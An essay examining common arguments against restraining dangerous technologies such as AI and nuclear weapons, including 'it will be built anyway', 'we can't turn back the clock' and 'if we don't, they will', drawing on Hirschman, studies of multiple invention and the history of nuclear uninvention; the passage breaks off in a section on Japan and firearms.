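# "We can't turn back the clock" and "if we don't, they will": arguments against restraining dangerous technology

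## Calls for restraint and the replies they meet

People who consider a technology dangerous sometimes call on its makers to show restraint, as they have with nuclear weapons, the genetic alteration of humans and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Restraint here means deliberately choosing not to develop or deploy a technology, or choosing to do so later, more slowly or less widely than one could.

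Critics of these proposals may deny the danger or think the benefits outweigh it. Two other replies are common, and people can give either while accepting that the danger is real. One is that the technology is coming, or has already arrived, whatever anyone decides. The other is that a rival will build it if we do not. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, gave both to a US Senate subcommittee that held hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. He told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" and urged them to balance the risks of abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026), a study of what witnesses and senators said at six of these hearings, quotes both remarks. The reply about rivals had already figured in the American decision in 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb.

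### Forms of restraint

The most complete form of restraint is never to start developing a technology, or to give it up for good. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the history of the subject, reserves the word "restraint" for roughly this, a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing or at least deploying something, and treats delay as milder. A wider sense that includes milder measures is more useful for following the arguments, because most actual proposals are of that kind.

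A pause stops a line of work for a time. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for a pause of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Pacing lets the work continue at a limited rate. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry for this in September 2026, in a dispute that Qi (2026) described from the Chinese side in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Another option is to limit deployment but not development. At the Senate hearings, Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Under conditional restraint, one party holds back only if others do the same.

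Restraint can take fairly ordinary forms. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses "slowing down" to mean anything that lowers the general speed of progress, moves effort from riskier projects to safer ones, or halts a category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. Funders could move their money, journals could withhold the details of a result, and governments could limit the supply of computing power. Laboratories could agree in advance what they will do if a system shows a specified ability. Grace complains that people hear "slow down", picture either sabotage or a utopian world treaty, and then stop thinking about it.

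The differences matter because a reply that works against one form of restraint may not work against another. The claim that somebody will build the technology eventually is, if true, a nearly decisive argument against giving it up for good. But it is a weak argument against a six-month pause, since the person proposing the pause may well agree that the technology will come and want the time for safety work. Grace criticizes the habit of treating a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, because a temporary delay can still be long enough to be useful.

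The claim that a rival will overtake us has force against a long pause by one country, less against a pause shorter than that country's lead, and none against an arrangement that effectively restrains the rival too. It also has little bearing on many limits on use. For example, a government could keep AI out of its primary schools without slowing its development of AI.

Saying that nobody will agree to a pause is also different from saying that a pause would not work. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of the proposal to pause AI, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. His political forecast may have been a good one, but it is not evidence that a pause would fail if governments imposed it.

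### The five replies as arguments

In ordinary speech, each reply is a sentence or less and leaves most of the reasoning unstated. Writing out the premises makes it easier to see what a person has to believe to accept the reply. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

The inevitability argument concerns things that nobody has built yet:

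1. If a technology is feasible and useful enough, someone will build it whatever anyone decides.
2. This technology is feasible and useful enough.
3. If someone will build it whatever anyone decides, restraint achieves nothing.
4. So restraint achieves nothing.

It is an open historical question whether people always build what is feasible and useful. The argument also assumes that if someone will eventually build a technology, restraint achieves nothing. That assumption is easier to overlook and probably weaker. Restraint could still delay the technology by ten years, change who builds it, or lead to better safeguards, and the delay or the safeguards may be all that advocates of restraint wanted.

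"We can't turn back the clock" is the irreversibility argument, and it concerns what already exists:

1. People already know how to make the technology.
2. Nobody can make them forget.
3. Restraint could work only if they forgot.
4. So restraint comes too late.

Few people dispute that knowledge lasts once it is widespread, but it is doubtful that restraint requires forgetting. The law forbids people to make many substances that any competent chemist knows how to make. Dally supported his remark about the genie by pointing out that AI algorithms are public and that software can be sent across the world at the press of a button. This is a good reason to think that existing programs will keep circulating, but not yet a reason to think that somebody must train the next, larger one. Leach observes that other speakers at the hearings also treated future developments as unstoppable.

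The competitor argument is the one in "if we don't, they will", where "they" are a rival state:

1. If we do not build the technology, a rival state will.
2. Nothing we do, including holding back ourselves, would lead the rival to hold back.
3. It would be worse for the rival to have the technology alone than for both of us to build it, with all the risks of building it in competition.
4. So we must build it.

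People who use the argument often state only the premise about what the rival will do, but the conclusion depends just as much on the other premises. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, rejects the claim that AI is inevitable in business and universities, though he allows that in national security the reasoning about rivals "has real purchase". He worries that surrendering to it completely makes people forget that adversaries can sometimes agree on limits, which casts doubt on the premise that nothing we do would lead the rival to hold back. Even if every premise is true, the argument does not establish how fast we must build, and keeping level with a rival may take much less than full speed.

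A single scientist or company can say something similar, "if I don't, someone else will", and this is the replacement argument:

1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it just as well and just as soon.
2. So my refusal would change nothing.
3. It is not wrong to do what changes nothing.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do the work.

These arguments depend on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if someone had chosen otherwise. Anyone who says "it would have happened anyway" therefore has to specify which outcome they mean. Suppose a neighbour leaves an old sofa on the pavement for anyone who wants it, and you carry it home. If you had left it, somebody else would have taken it within the hour. The sofa would have been gone by evening either way, but it is in your living room because you took it.

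The replacement argument also rests on a moral premise, that one may do something if refusing would change nothing, and facts about the labour market cannot establish it. Its conclusion that one may do the work is weaker than the competitor argument's conclusion that one has a duty to. According to the newsletter Obsolete, people at AI companies who use the replacement argument add that someone else would do the work less responsibly. This turns the permission into something like a duty, but it also contradicts the claim that refusing would change nothing, so a speaker cannot rely on both.

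The obvious answer to the competitor argument is to propose that both sides hold back, and the cheating objection is the answer to that:

1. An agreement to hold back protects us only if the rival keeps it.
2. The rival could break it without our finding out in time.
3. The rival would gain by breaking it, and so would break it.
4. Keeping an agreement that the rival breaks is worse for us than having no agreement.
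5. So we should not make one.

This is the only one of the five replies aimed specifically at conditional restraint. Much depends on what "in time" means. The honest side only has to catch a serious violation early enough to resume work before falling too far behind. A state that believes the technology endangers its own people may also have less to gain from cheating than this reply implies.

### Futility, jeopardy and perversity

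Political reform has met the same kind of reply. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture he later developed into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) found the same few arguments recurring over two centuries of opposition, first to equal civil rights, then to the wider vote, then to the welfare state. Opponents seldom attacked the goal of a reform, because the goal was popular. They endorsed it, sincerely or not, and argued that the proposed action would not serve it. People who argue against restraining a technology likewise say they share the concern about its dangers but that the proposed remedy won't work.

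Hirschman sorted the objections into three patterns. The futility thesis is that the reform will change nothing. The perversity thesis is that it will bring about the opposite of what its supporters want. The jeopardy thesis is that the reform might work but would endanger something valuable that people already have. By this Hirschman meant danger to earlier reforms. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) defines jeopardy more broadly, as a danger to any other goal or value, such as liberty or economic growth, which fits disputes about technology better.

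The inevitability and irreversibility arguments, along with the replacement argument in its plain form, are futility claims, which hold that restraint will have no effect. The competitor argument is usually a jeopardy claim, which holds that restraint endangers a country's lead or security. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made such a claim in September 2026 when he said that a moratorium on AI would cost the United States its competitive edge over China, a remark Qi takes from Reuters. When the concern is the world's safety rather than one country's position, the competitor argument becomes a perversity claim. An essay in Time sets out this version, in which a pause by a safer laboratory may leave a more reckless one in control of the future, so that caution raises the risk it was meant to lower. The cheating objection combines futility and jeopardy, since it holds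 that cheating would make an agreement futile and endanger the side that keeps it.

Sorting the replies is useful because each type calls for different evidence. A futility claim is true only if restraint has almost no effect on timing, safeguards or the final outcome. A jeopardy claim requires weighing two unlike goods against each other, and Hirschman thought it generally less persuasive for that reason. A perversity claim is about the net effect, but it is easy to show a harmful side effect and forget to weigh it against the benefits. Hirschman's example is the seat belt. Some drivers may grow careless because they are wearing one and cause accidents that would not otherwise have happened, but total deaths are quite unlikely to rise.

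The same subtraction applies to a careful developer who pauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of leading and a careless one 20 per cent, and that the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if the careful one leads and 20 per cent if the careless one does. The overall risk is then 12 per cent. Suppose also that a pause halves the careful developer's own risk, to 5 per cent, but reduces its chance of leading. The pause backfires only if it raises the careless developer's chance of leading from 20 per cent to more than about 47 per cent. With some other numbers, a much smaller increase would be enough. The objection that "the less careful would lead" may therefore be true, and a real drawback of pausing, without showing that a pause does more harm than good.

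The patterns can also conflict with each other. Hirschman remarked that it is difficult to argue both that a reform will have no effect and that it will be sharply counterproductive, so different critics tend to make the two claims. In disputes about technology, one speaker often makes both. If AI will arrive in much the same way whatever the United States does, it is hard to see how an American pause could be a disaster. Leach points to a related oddity in the hearings, where industry witnesses described AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that regulation might stall it. A speaker can avoid the contradiction by saying that the technology is certain to arrive but that who will lead is still open, which means giving up the claim that our choices make no difference.

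Using the arguments Hirschman described does not make someone a reactionary, though his title may suggest it. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* objects that the patterns describe conservatism in general and do not distinguish reaction from it, and Hirschman himself wrote that reformers use them too when they are out of power. In a later essay for The American Prospect, he added some arguments that reformers favour and ought to give up. One is that disaster will follow unless we act at once, whatever the consequences of acting. Another is that the tide of history is on our side, which he called the counterpart of the futility thesis. Campaigners for a pause are prone to the first. Enthusiasts for a technology can combine the second with the futility thesis, because in this dispute they are both resisting a reform and promoting a change.

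### Whether a reply is sound, and what it does to an audience

Recognising a reply as a futility claim does not refute it, because some reforms are futile. Hirschman gave equal weight to the claims that opponents of reform constantly appeal to perverse effects and that such effects are much rarer than the appeals suggest, but he did not deny that they occur. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* similarly finds that arguments of all three patterns are sometimes supported by evidence and often speculation without any. Only the facts of the particular case can show which kind a given argument is.

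Eisikovits advises readers to notice who is calling AI inevitable, since companies that sell it have an obvious interest in people believing so. This is sensible advice about how far to trust a speaker, but it has no bearing on the argument once the premises are stated and anyone can check them.

The reply's effect on an audience is separate from its soundness, since a legislature may accept a poor argument or reject a good one. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes as its motto a line in which the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen grant that technology may not drive history but point out that influential people's belief that it does still has consequences. In debates over restraint, one possible consequence is that the belief helps to make itself true. A legislator who is sure that no pause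 can happen will not spend a year drafting one. If enough legislators are sure, no pause happens, and the forecast looks correct in retrospect even if a serious attempt would have succeeded.

It is harder to show that a phrase affects its audience than to show that it is common. Leach argues that senators took up the idea of inevitability from industry witnesses, and that it narrowed what the senators thought they could do. Her quotations show the two groups using the same language, but they show less clearly which group got it from the other. Senator Cory Booker said at the first of the six hearings that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Dally did not testify until the third.

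## "It will be built anyway": technological inevitability

The first premise of the inevitability argument is that someone will build whatever is feasible and useful enough. It belongs to an older theory called technological determinism, which makes two claims: that technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of what people decide, and that it then shapes the society around it. Someone can accept the second claim without the first, believing that the car remade the American suburb but that Americans could have chosen to have fewer cars. The inevitability argument needs only the first claim.

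### Determinism and its critics

Few scholars defend technological determinism in full. Clive Lawson says its falsity is one of the few things recent writers on technology agree on, though he thinks their agreement hides an unsolved problem. According to Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, the political theorist Langdon Winner observed in 2001 that much scholarship goes into discrediting determinism and that talk of inevitability was no longer fashionable among academics. Legislators and company executives have continued to talk that way.

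Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology studies, distinguished four kinds of technological determinism in her chapter *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). Justificatory determinism is an excuse, as when an employer tells staff that new machines, not management, are the reason for redundancies. Descriptive determinism says that technology develops and society changes in response, without much attempt to explain why. Methodological determinism is the principle that research on a society should start with the tools it has. Normative determinism is the view that technology has escaped political control, because its systems have grown too large or because efficiency has replaced every other standard.

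A witness who tells a legislature that nobody can stop AI may be excusing his own company's plans, sincerely describing what he sees, or both. Normative determinism is held mostly by critics of technology, and it supports a different conclusion, that if politics has lost control of technology, there is reason to try to regain it.

Winner had written the classic study of that worry, *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In his account, people adopt a system for some purpose, find that it needs suppliers, trained staff and favourable laws, and after some years adjust their goals to what the system can deliver. He called the last step reverse adaptation. He did not think machines have wills, and at each step somebody could have chosen differently, even if nobody chose the result. Technology and Society describes a similar resignation in accounts that treat AI as basically out of control and guardrails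 as the most people can hope to put up.

*Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, distinguishes hard determinism, in which technology itself causes historical change, from soft determinism, in which it is one strong influence among economic, political and cultural ones. In one essay, the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technologies arrive in a rough order because each depends on earlier knowledge and manufacturing skill. But he thought determinism applied only to a period when capitalism had unleashed technical change and the institutions that might direct it were still rudimentary. If he was right, determinism describes societies that lack such institutions, and proposals for restraint are attempts to build them.

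### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives an unusually careful version of the claim that everything feasible gets built. His technological completion conjecture holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

According to this argument, if nobody funds a line of work, the capability it would have produced is only delayed. Research elsewhere continues to improve instruments and general understanding, until either another route to the same capability opens or the neglected route becomes so easy that it takes very little effort. A small laboratory might then be able to do what would have taken a national programme a century earlier.

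The conjecture's condition is that research as a whole continues. A ban on one technology leaves the rest of science running, so the condition still holds and the conjecture, if true, implies that the ban will eventually fail. Bostrom points out that the conjecture would be false if people could have developed some important capability but never did, even though research continued. A successful permanent ban on such a capability would be a counterexample. Citing the conjecture as proof that permanent bans fail is therefore circular, because one has to know whether they fail before one can believe the conjecture.

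The condition that research continues also matters for dangerous technologies because a catastrophe could end research. This possibility hardly matters for most inventions, but some critics of a technology fear that it could destroy civilisation. If they are right, building it early might end research, and many other capabilities would never arrive. Someone who assumes that research will continue whatever we build has already assumed that these critics are wrong.

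The conjecture is also much weaker than what people usually mean by "it will be built anyway." It gives no dates, so someone who wants a ten-year delay could accept it. It is about capabilities, and several quite different technologies may provide the same capability. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place at the time.

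### What simultaneous invention shows

The best historical evidence for inevitability is that different people have often made the same invention independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases and concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Kelly (2010) uses their work to argue for inevitability in *What Technology Wants*, quoting their question, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

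The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, his word for discoveries made independently more than once, and that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. One explanation is that other people were working toward the same result and stopped when they read that somebody had reached it. That must often be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since any discovery made only once can count as a multiple that publication cut short.

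Merton's preconditions for discovery are useful to advocates of restraint. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Restraint can do little about accumulated knowledge, but funding, law and professional disapproval all affect how many people work on a problem, so the second condition depends partly on policy.

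A list of coincidences shows that independent invention happens, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy collected attempts to measure the rate. In several scientific fields, about 2 or 3 per cent of results were also found independently by someone else. Among American patent applications, the figure was around 0.02 per cent. If an abandoned project has a 2 or 3 per cent chance each year of someone else making the discovery, it is more likely than not that nobody will have made it twenty years later.

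Important inventions are different, because more people look for them. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found that 105 of them had more than one plausible inventor at work or on record, and in 72 cases more than one succeeded or nearly did. Clancy likewise concludes that the main advances in human knowledge don't depend on particular inventors, though minor ones do. The technologies people propose to restrain nearly always have obvious value in advance, so the higher rates of multiple invention apply to them, which supports the inevitability argument.

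Multiple discovery, in which different people independently make the same discovery, is weaker evidence about timing. Clancy supposes, for illustration, that an important discovery has a 10 per cent chance each year of being made by somebody else. The chance that somebody makes it within twenty years is then 88 per cent, which most people would call close to inevitable, yet the average wait is still about ten years. Such waits are easy to miss in the historical lists of multiple discoveries, because the discoveries do not have to be simultaneous. Ogburn and Thomas counted Gregor Mendel's results on heredity, from 1865, together with their rediscovery by three botanists in 1900. One of their entries in geometry pairs Saccheri in 1733 with Lobachevsky in 1840. Most of the entries are much closer together, but a list that includes gaps of 35 and 107 years cannot show that stopping one inventor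 would have made no difference to when an invention appeared.

Potter later tried to measure the waits directly. In *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026), which the blog (Roughly) Daily reprints in large part, he had the AI model Claude estimate when 166 major inventions first became possible. By its estimates, 90 per cent were made within 50 years of becoming straightforward. All 60 of the inventions since 1900 were made within that time, and three quarters of those within ten years. Potter warns that these are an AI's best guesses, not historians' findings. If they are roughly right, modern societies leave fewer feasible inventions unmade than earlier ones did, which also supports the determinist's case.

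But whether a wait is short depends on the purpose. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), which discusses Potter's results, puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, once engines were light enough, and says the Wright brothers were only just behind it in 1903. Fifteen years is a short time in a history of technology, but it would be a long time for people who want to write safety rules.

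A more basic limit of all this evidence is that the lists include only things that somebody invented. They therefore leave out the longest waits, such as the wait for an invention that was possible in 1850 and that nobody has made yet. This means we cannot use them to estimate what share of feasible technologies people eventually build. That would require a list of technologies that were feasible and wanted but never built, which is hard to compile, although the record of technologies that people have deliberately given up supplies a few entries.

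The lists are also full of theorems, instruments and devices that one or two people could produce with modest means. Having an idea is different from carrying out a large engineering project. Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor-like device in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs had one that worked, and Potter thinks the materials of the time would almost certainly have prevented anyone from building Lilienfeld's. Several groups tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. Large projects also need continued funding. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator already under construction in Texas, mainly because of its cost. Physicists in Europe found the Higgs boson in 2012 with a less powerful machine, and nobody has built one with the energy planned for Texas.

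Engineers do develop the same technology in parallel when the motive is strong enough, as Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany did with the jet engine in the 1930s. Frontier AI combines ideas and engineering. Several groups may well think of the same algorithms at about the same time, but few organisations can obtain the chips, electricity and money needed to train the largest systems.

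### "Eventually" and "now", "someone" and "this form"

Physicists did find the Higgs boson, but in another country, with a different machine, and probably some years later than they would have with the Texas collider. Whether "it would have happened anyway" is true depends on which outcome "it" refers to.

The form a dangerous technology takes may matter more than whether it arrives. By the early 1950s, it was very likely that both the Soviet Union and the West would build nuclear power stations. But that did not make it inevitable that the Soviet ones would lack the heavy containment buildings that became standard in the West. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had none. Although Kelly believes in inevitability, he makes a similar distinction in a later book, where he says that telephony was inevitable but the iPhone was not.

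Timing can matter even when a technology is certain to arrive. Suppose it will arrive either now or in two years. If it arrives now, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If it arrives after two years of safety work, the chance is 15 per cent, so the delay reduces the risk by five percentage points. But people must also do without the technology's benefits for those two years, and if it would have cured diseases, some of them will die waiting.

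Leaving aside complications such as discounting, the delay is worthwhile if the harm from the disaster would outweigh forty years of the benefits, because five per cent of forty years is two years. A factory fire would fall far short of that threshold, while a disaster that killed most people would easily exceed it. The example also assumes that somebody uses the two years to do the safety work and that the work succeeds. Waiting without doing it would delay the benefits just as long without reducing the risk.

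A low chance of success doesn't change the balance between a delay's expected benefits and losses, though a determinist may object that the attempt will probably fail. If it has only an even chance of working, the expected reduction in risk falls from five points to two and a half, and the expected loss of benefits falls from two years to one. A low chance of success weakens the case for delay only when the attempt causes losses even if it fails, such as ground lost to a rival. The competitor argument is about these losses, and it is a much better objection to the delay than inevitability is.

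### Moore's law and expectations that come true

A forecast of inevitable progress sometimes helps to produce that progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and projected that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The projection, known as Moore's law, held up well for decades, and people often cite it as proof that technology advances at its own pace.

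Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, was accurate partly because thousands of people planned around it. A chip maker that expected its competitors to keep to that pace set its own research budget to match. Equipment suppliers built the tools they thought chip makers would want by then, and software companies wrote programs for chips that did not exist yet. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps that set out which improvements it would need and in which year. Nothing in physics required this pace, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

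Expectation alone was not enough. Progress slowed in the 2010s as transistors approached the size of a few dozen atoms and each new factory cost more, although everyone in the industry wanted the old pace to continue. A shared belief can affect how fast a technology develops, but it can do very little beyond the limits set by physics and money. So a successful forecast does not show that choices were irrelevant to the outcome. Expectations could also slow a technology. If investors came to believe that governments were about to restrict it, some would put their money elsewhere before any law had passed.

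This history also partly supports the determinist view. A single chip maker that stopped believing in Moore's law in 1995 would have lost its customers without slowing the industry. No company could change the pace alone, even though the pace was entirely the result of what the companies did.

### Predictable without being fated

The best defence of inevitability is that when many separate people have strong reasons to build something, and the means to do it, one of them probably will. This does not require technology to have any logic of its own. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* gives two requirements for an invention: it must be technically possible, and there must be a market for it. If both hold in many places at once, a forecaster can reasonably predict the invention without knowing who the inventor will be, even though each person who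 could build it is free to refuse.

Rush-hour traffic is predictable in this way. Anyone who knows a city can say which bridge will be jammed on Friday at five. Any driver could stay at home, but one driver's absence would not clear the jam. The jam is predictable because drivers' incentives are stable, and a city can reduce it by changing them. When Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth.

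When a technology is predictable because people have strong reasons to build it, the prediction holds only if those reasons stay the same. Liability law, taxes, licensing and prohibition all change what a builder stands to gain, and most proposals for restraint would use one or more of them. People who reply that incentives make the technology inevitable are describing the situation that the proposal is meant to change.

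A determinist can say that the incentives are strong enough to defeat attempts to change them, because companies that expect to profit will lobby against the law and governments that want the technology for their armies will exempt themselves. The world also has nearly two hundred governments, while Stockholm had a single city council. This argument is serious and probably right in some cases, but it depends on how many actors could build the technology, what it would cost them and how easily others could see them doing it. "It will be built anyway" is close to the truth for something cheap that thousands of people could make at home. If a project needs billions of dollars and equipment from a few suppliers, whether it goes ahead depends on decisions by a fairly small number of companies and governments, and some of the people who call it inevitable may be making those decisions.

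## "We can't turn back the clock": what can and cannot be undone

People usually make the irreversibility argument with the image of a clock that can't be turned back or a genie that can't be put back in its bottle. In *What's Wrong with the World* (1910), the English writer G. K. Chesterton answered that a clock is a human construction and that a finger can put it back to any hour. He meant that people made their institutions and can remake them. His answer is too simple, because moving a clock's hands does not reverse time, but some effects of an invention can be undone.

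Few dangerous technologies are like the genie in the bottle, which is released in a single moment and then needs nobody's help. The materials in a nuclear warhead decay, so a state that stopped inspecting its warheads and replacing their parts would eventually be unable to rely on them.

### Four things that might be irreversible

When people say that nobody can undo an invention, they may be talking about the knowledge that it is possible, the knowledge of how to make it, the industry that makes it, or the copies already in use.

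Knowledge that a technology is possible is probably permanent, and one demonstration is enough to spread it. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, describes how this happened with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had only a modest research project until the Americans bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then made the bomb a top priority, partly because it felt threatened by the West. The British test of 1952 undermined a French belief that only a superpower could build one, and China's test in 1964 had a similar effect in developing countries. None of these explosions revealed a design, but they showed other governments that an attempt could succeed.

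Knowledge of how to build a technology survives well in books but less reliably in the habits and judgment of the people who build it.

An industry is easier to stop, because somebody has to keep paying for it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a state would need to build a nuclear weapon besides the will to do it. His list, which he calls incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that to make disarmament hard to reverse, states would have to take apart the whole system of materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons.

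Whether anyone can remove the existing copies of a technology depends on the technology. Nuclear warheads are heavy and closely guarded, and their owners know how many they have. The world's total has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. By contrast, nobody could collect every copy of a popular computer file.

### Why more need not follow

Even if the knowledge really is permanent, people will go on making the technology only if some of those who know how also have the motive and the means. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece, recalls that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs and that other physicists spent years on a rocket driven by nuclear explosions. People remember both ideas, but nobody is carrying them out. These are fairly easy cases, because hardly anyone wanted the results. Leaded petrol is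 a harder case. It was cheap and prevented engine knock, and refiners still know how to make it, but one government after another banned it for cars until Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

A defender of the argument can still claim, more modestly, that a ban needs enforcement for as long as the danger lasts, because the knowledge survives and someone could always start again. This is true, and the enforcement may be expensive. But the irreversibility argument was supposed to show that it is too late for restraint, however much we spend on it.

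Going from an existing technology to a more powerful successor is a longer step. When the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945, nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, so stopping at the atomic bomb would not have required anyone to forget anything. American physicists had an early design, but doubts about whether it would work helped delay the project until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a better one in 1951.

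People do not always build a more powerful version of a technology when they know how. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, which its designers could have made roughly twice as powerful, and no state has tested a larger one since. More accurate missiles had made such huge bombs unnecessary, which mattered more than self-restraint.

### Skills that die out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons could partly be lost, although most people assume it is permanent. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words or diagrams. Children learn to ride a bicycle, for example, by trying, with somebody to show them, and written instructions would be little use. Such skills decay without practice and can die out if the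 last practitioners train no successors. If weapons design stopped for perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of it. Humanity would then, "in an important (though qualified) sense", have uninvented nuclear weapons.

Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Its physicists already understood the theory well and expected the rest to be straightforward. As the two sociologists recalled in The Independent, the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join because the job would be too easy. The first plan called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

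MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that their enormous computer programs left out major pieces of the physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the force of the test explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They compensated with judgment acquired by working beside senior colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One man had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and given up. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, so a few retirements could matter.

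The third body of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, supplied a diagram and detailed description of the American weapon. The Soviet team still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and it needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Its wartime plan for an atomic research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, assumed fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers. The British bomb had taken five years and differed somewhat from the American design.

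Later programmes had similar trouble. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a bomb design that had worked in a test, but Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies but lacked skilled people. It had no bomb by 1991, after about fifteen years of work, although an Israeli air raid had also disabled its reactor in 1981.

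These durations are weaker evidence than they seem. Nearly every programme also had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design, and few could spend what the Americans had spent during the war. So nobody can tell how much of the delay came from missing skills, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit. They also admit that designers had a reason to stress their own judgment, because a nuclear test ban threatened their work, though colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered.

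Reinvention may also be easier than invention, since the second team knows that the task is possible and which approaches worked. The study contains some evidence for this objection, as three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the transition faster than it had. Civilian nuclear power also keeps many of the relevant skills in use, whatever happens to the weapons laboratories.

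Another objection comes from a secret American experiment of the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information. They succeeded, which counts against the idea that only apprentices can learn the craft. But they did not have to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British teams had found building one the hardest part.

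Weapons laboratories have also tried to preserve their skills without testing. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and the anthropologist Gusterson (2005) described how its scientists were using simulations to train successors who would look after weapons they could not test. They were also trying to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s stored in old filing cabinets. An earlier pause in testing, which began in 1958, gives some reason for caution about relying on simulations. Designers came to trust their computer programs more as the pause went on, especially after some senior staff left. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons.

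In the 2000s American engineers found that they could no longer make a material used in one of their older warheads, because few records survived and most of the people who had made it were gone. They eventually made it again, after years of work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's case seems to support a long delay of this kind rather than a permanent loss. A state that had abandoned nuclear weapons for two generations could probably recover them, but it would need years, and other governments might notice before it finished. "Uninvention" overstates this, but a delay of several years could still matter a great deal to the state's neighbours.

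### Did Japan give up the gun?

Advocates of restraint have sometimes cited a country that supposedly did turn back the clock. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan adopted firearms in the sixteenth century, became very good at making and using them, and then stopped using them for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". In a passage quoted in a Nippon Foundation essay, Perrin offered Japan as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. He also thought its example proved that a society can be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved this.

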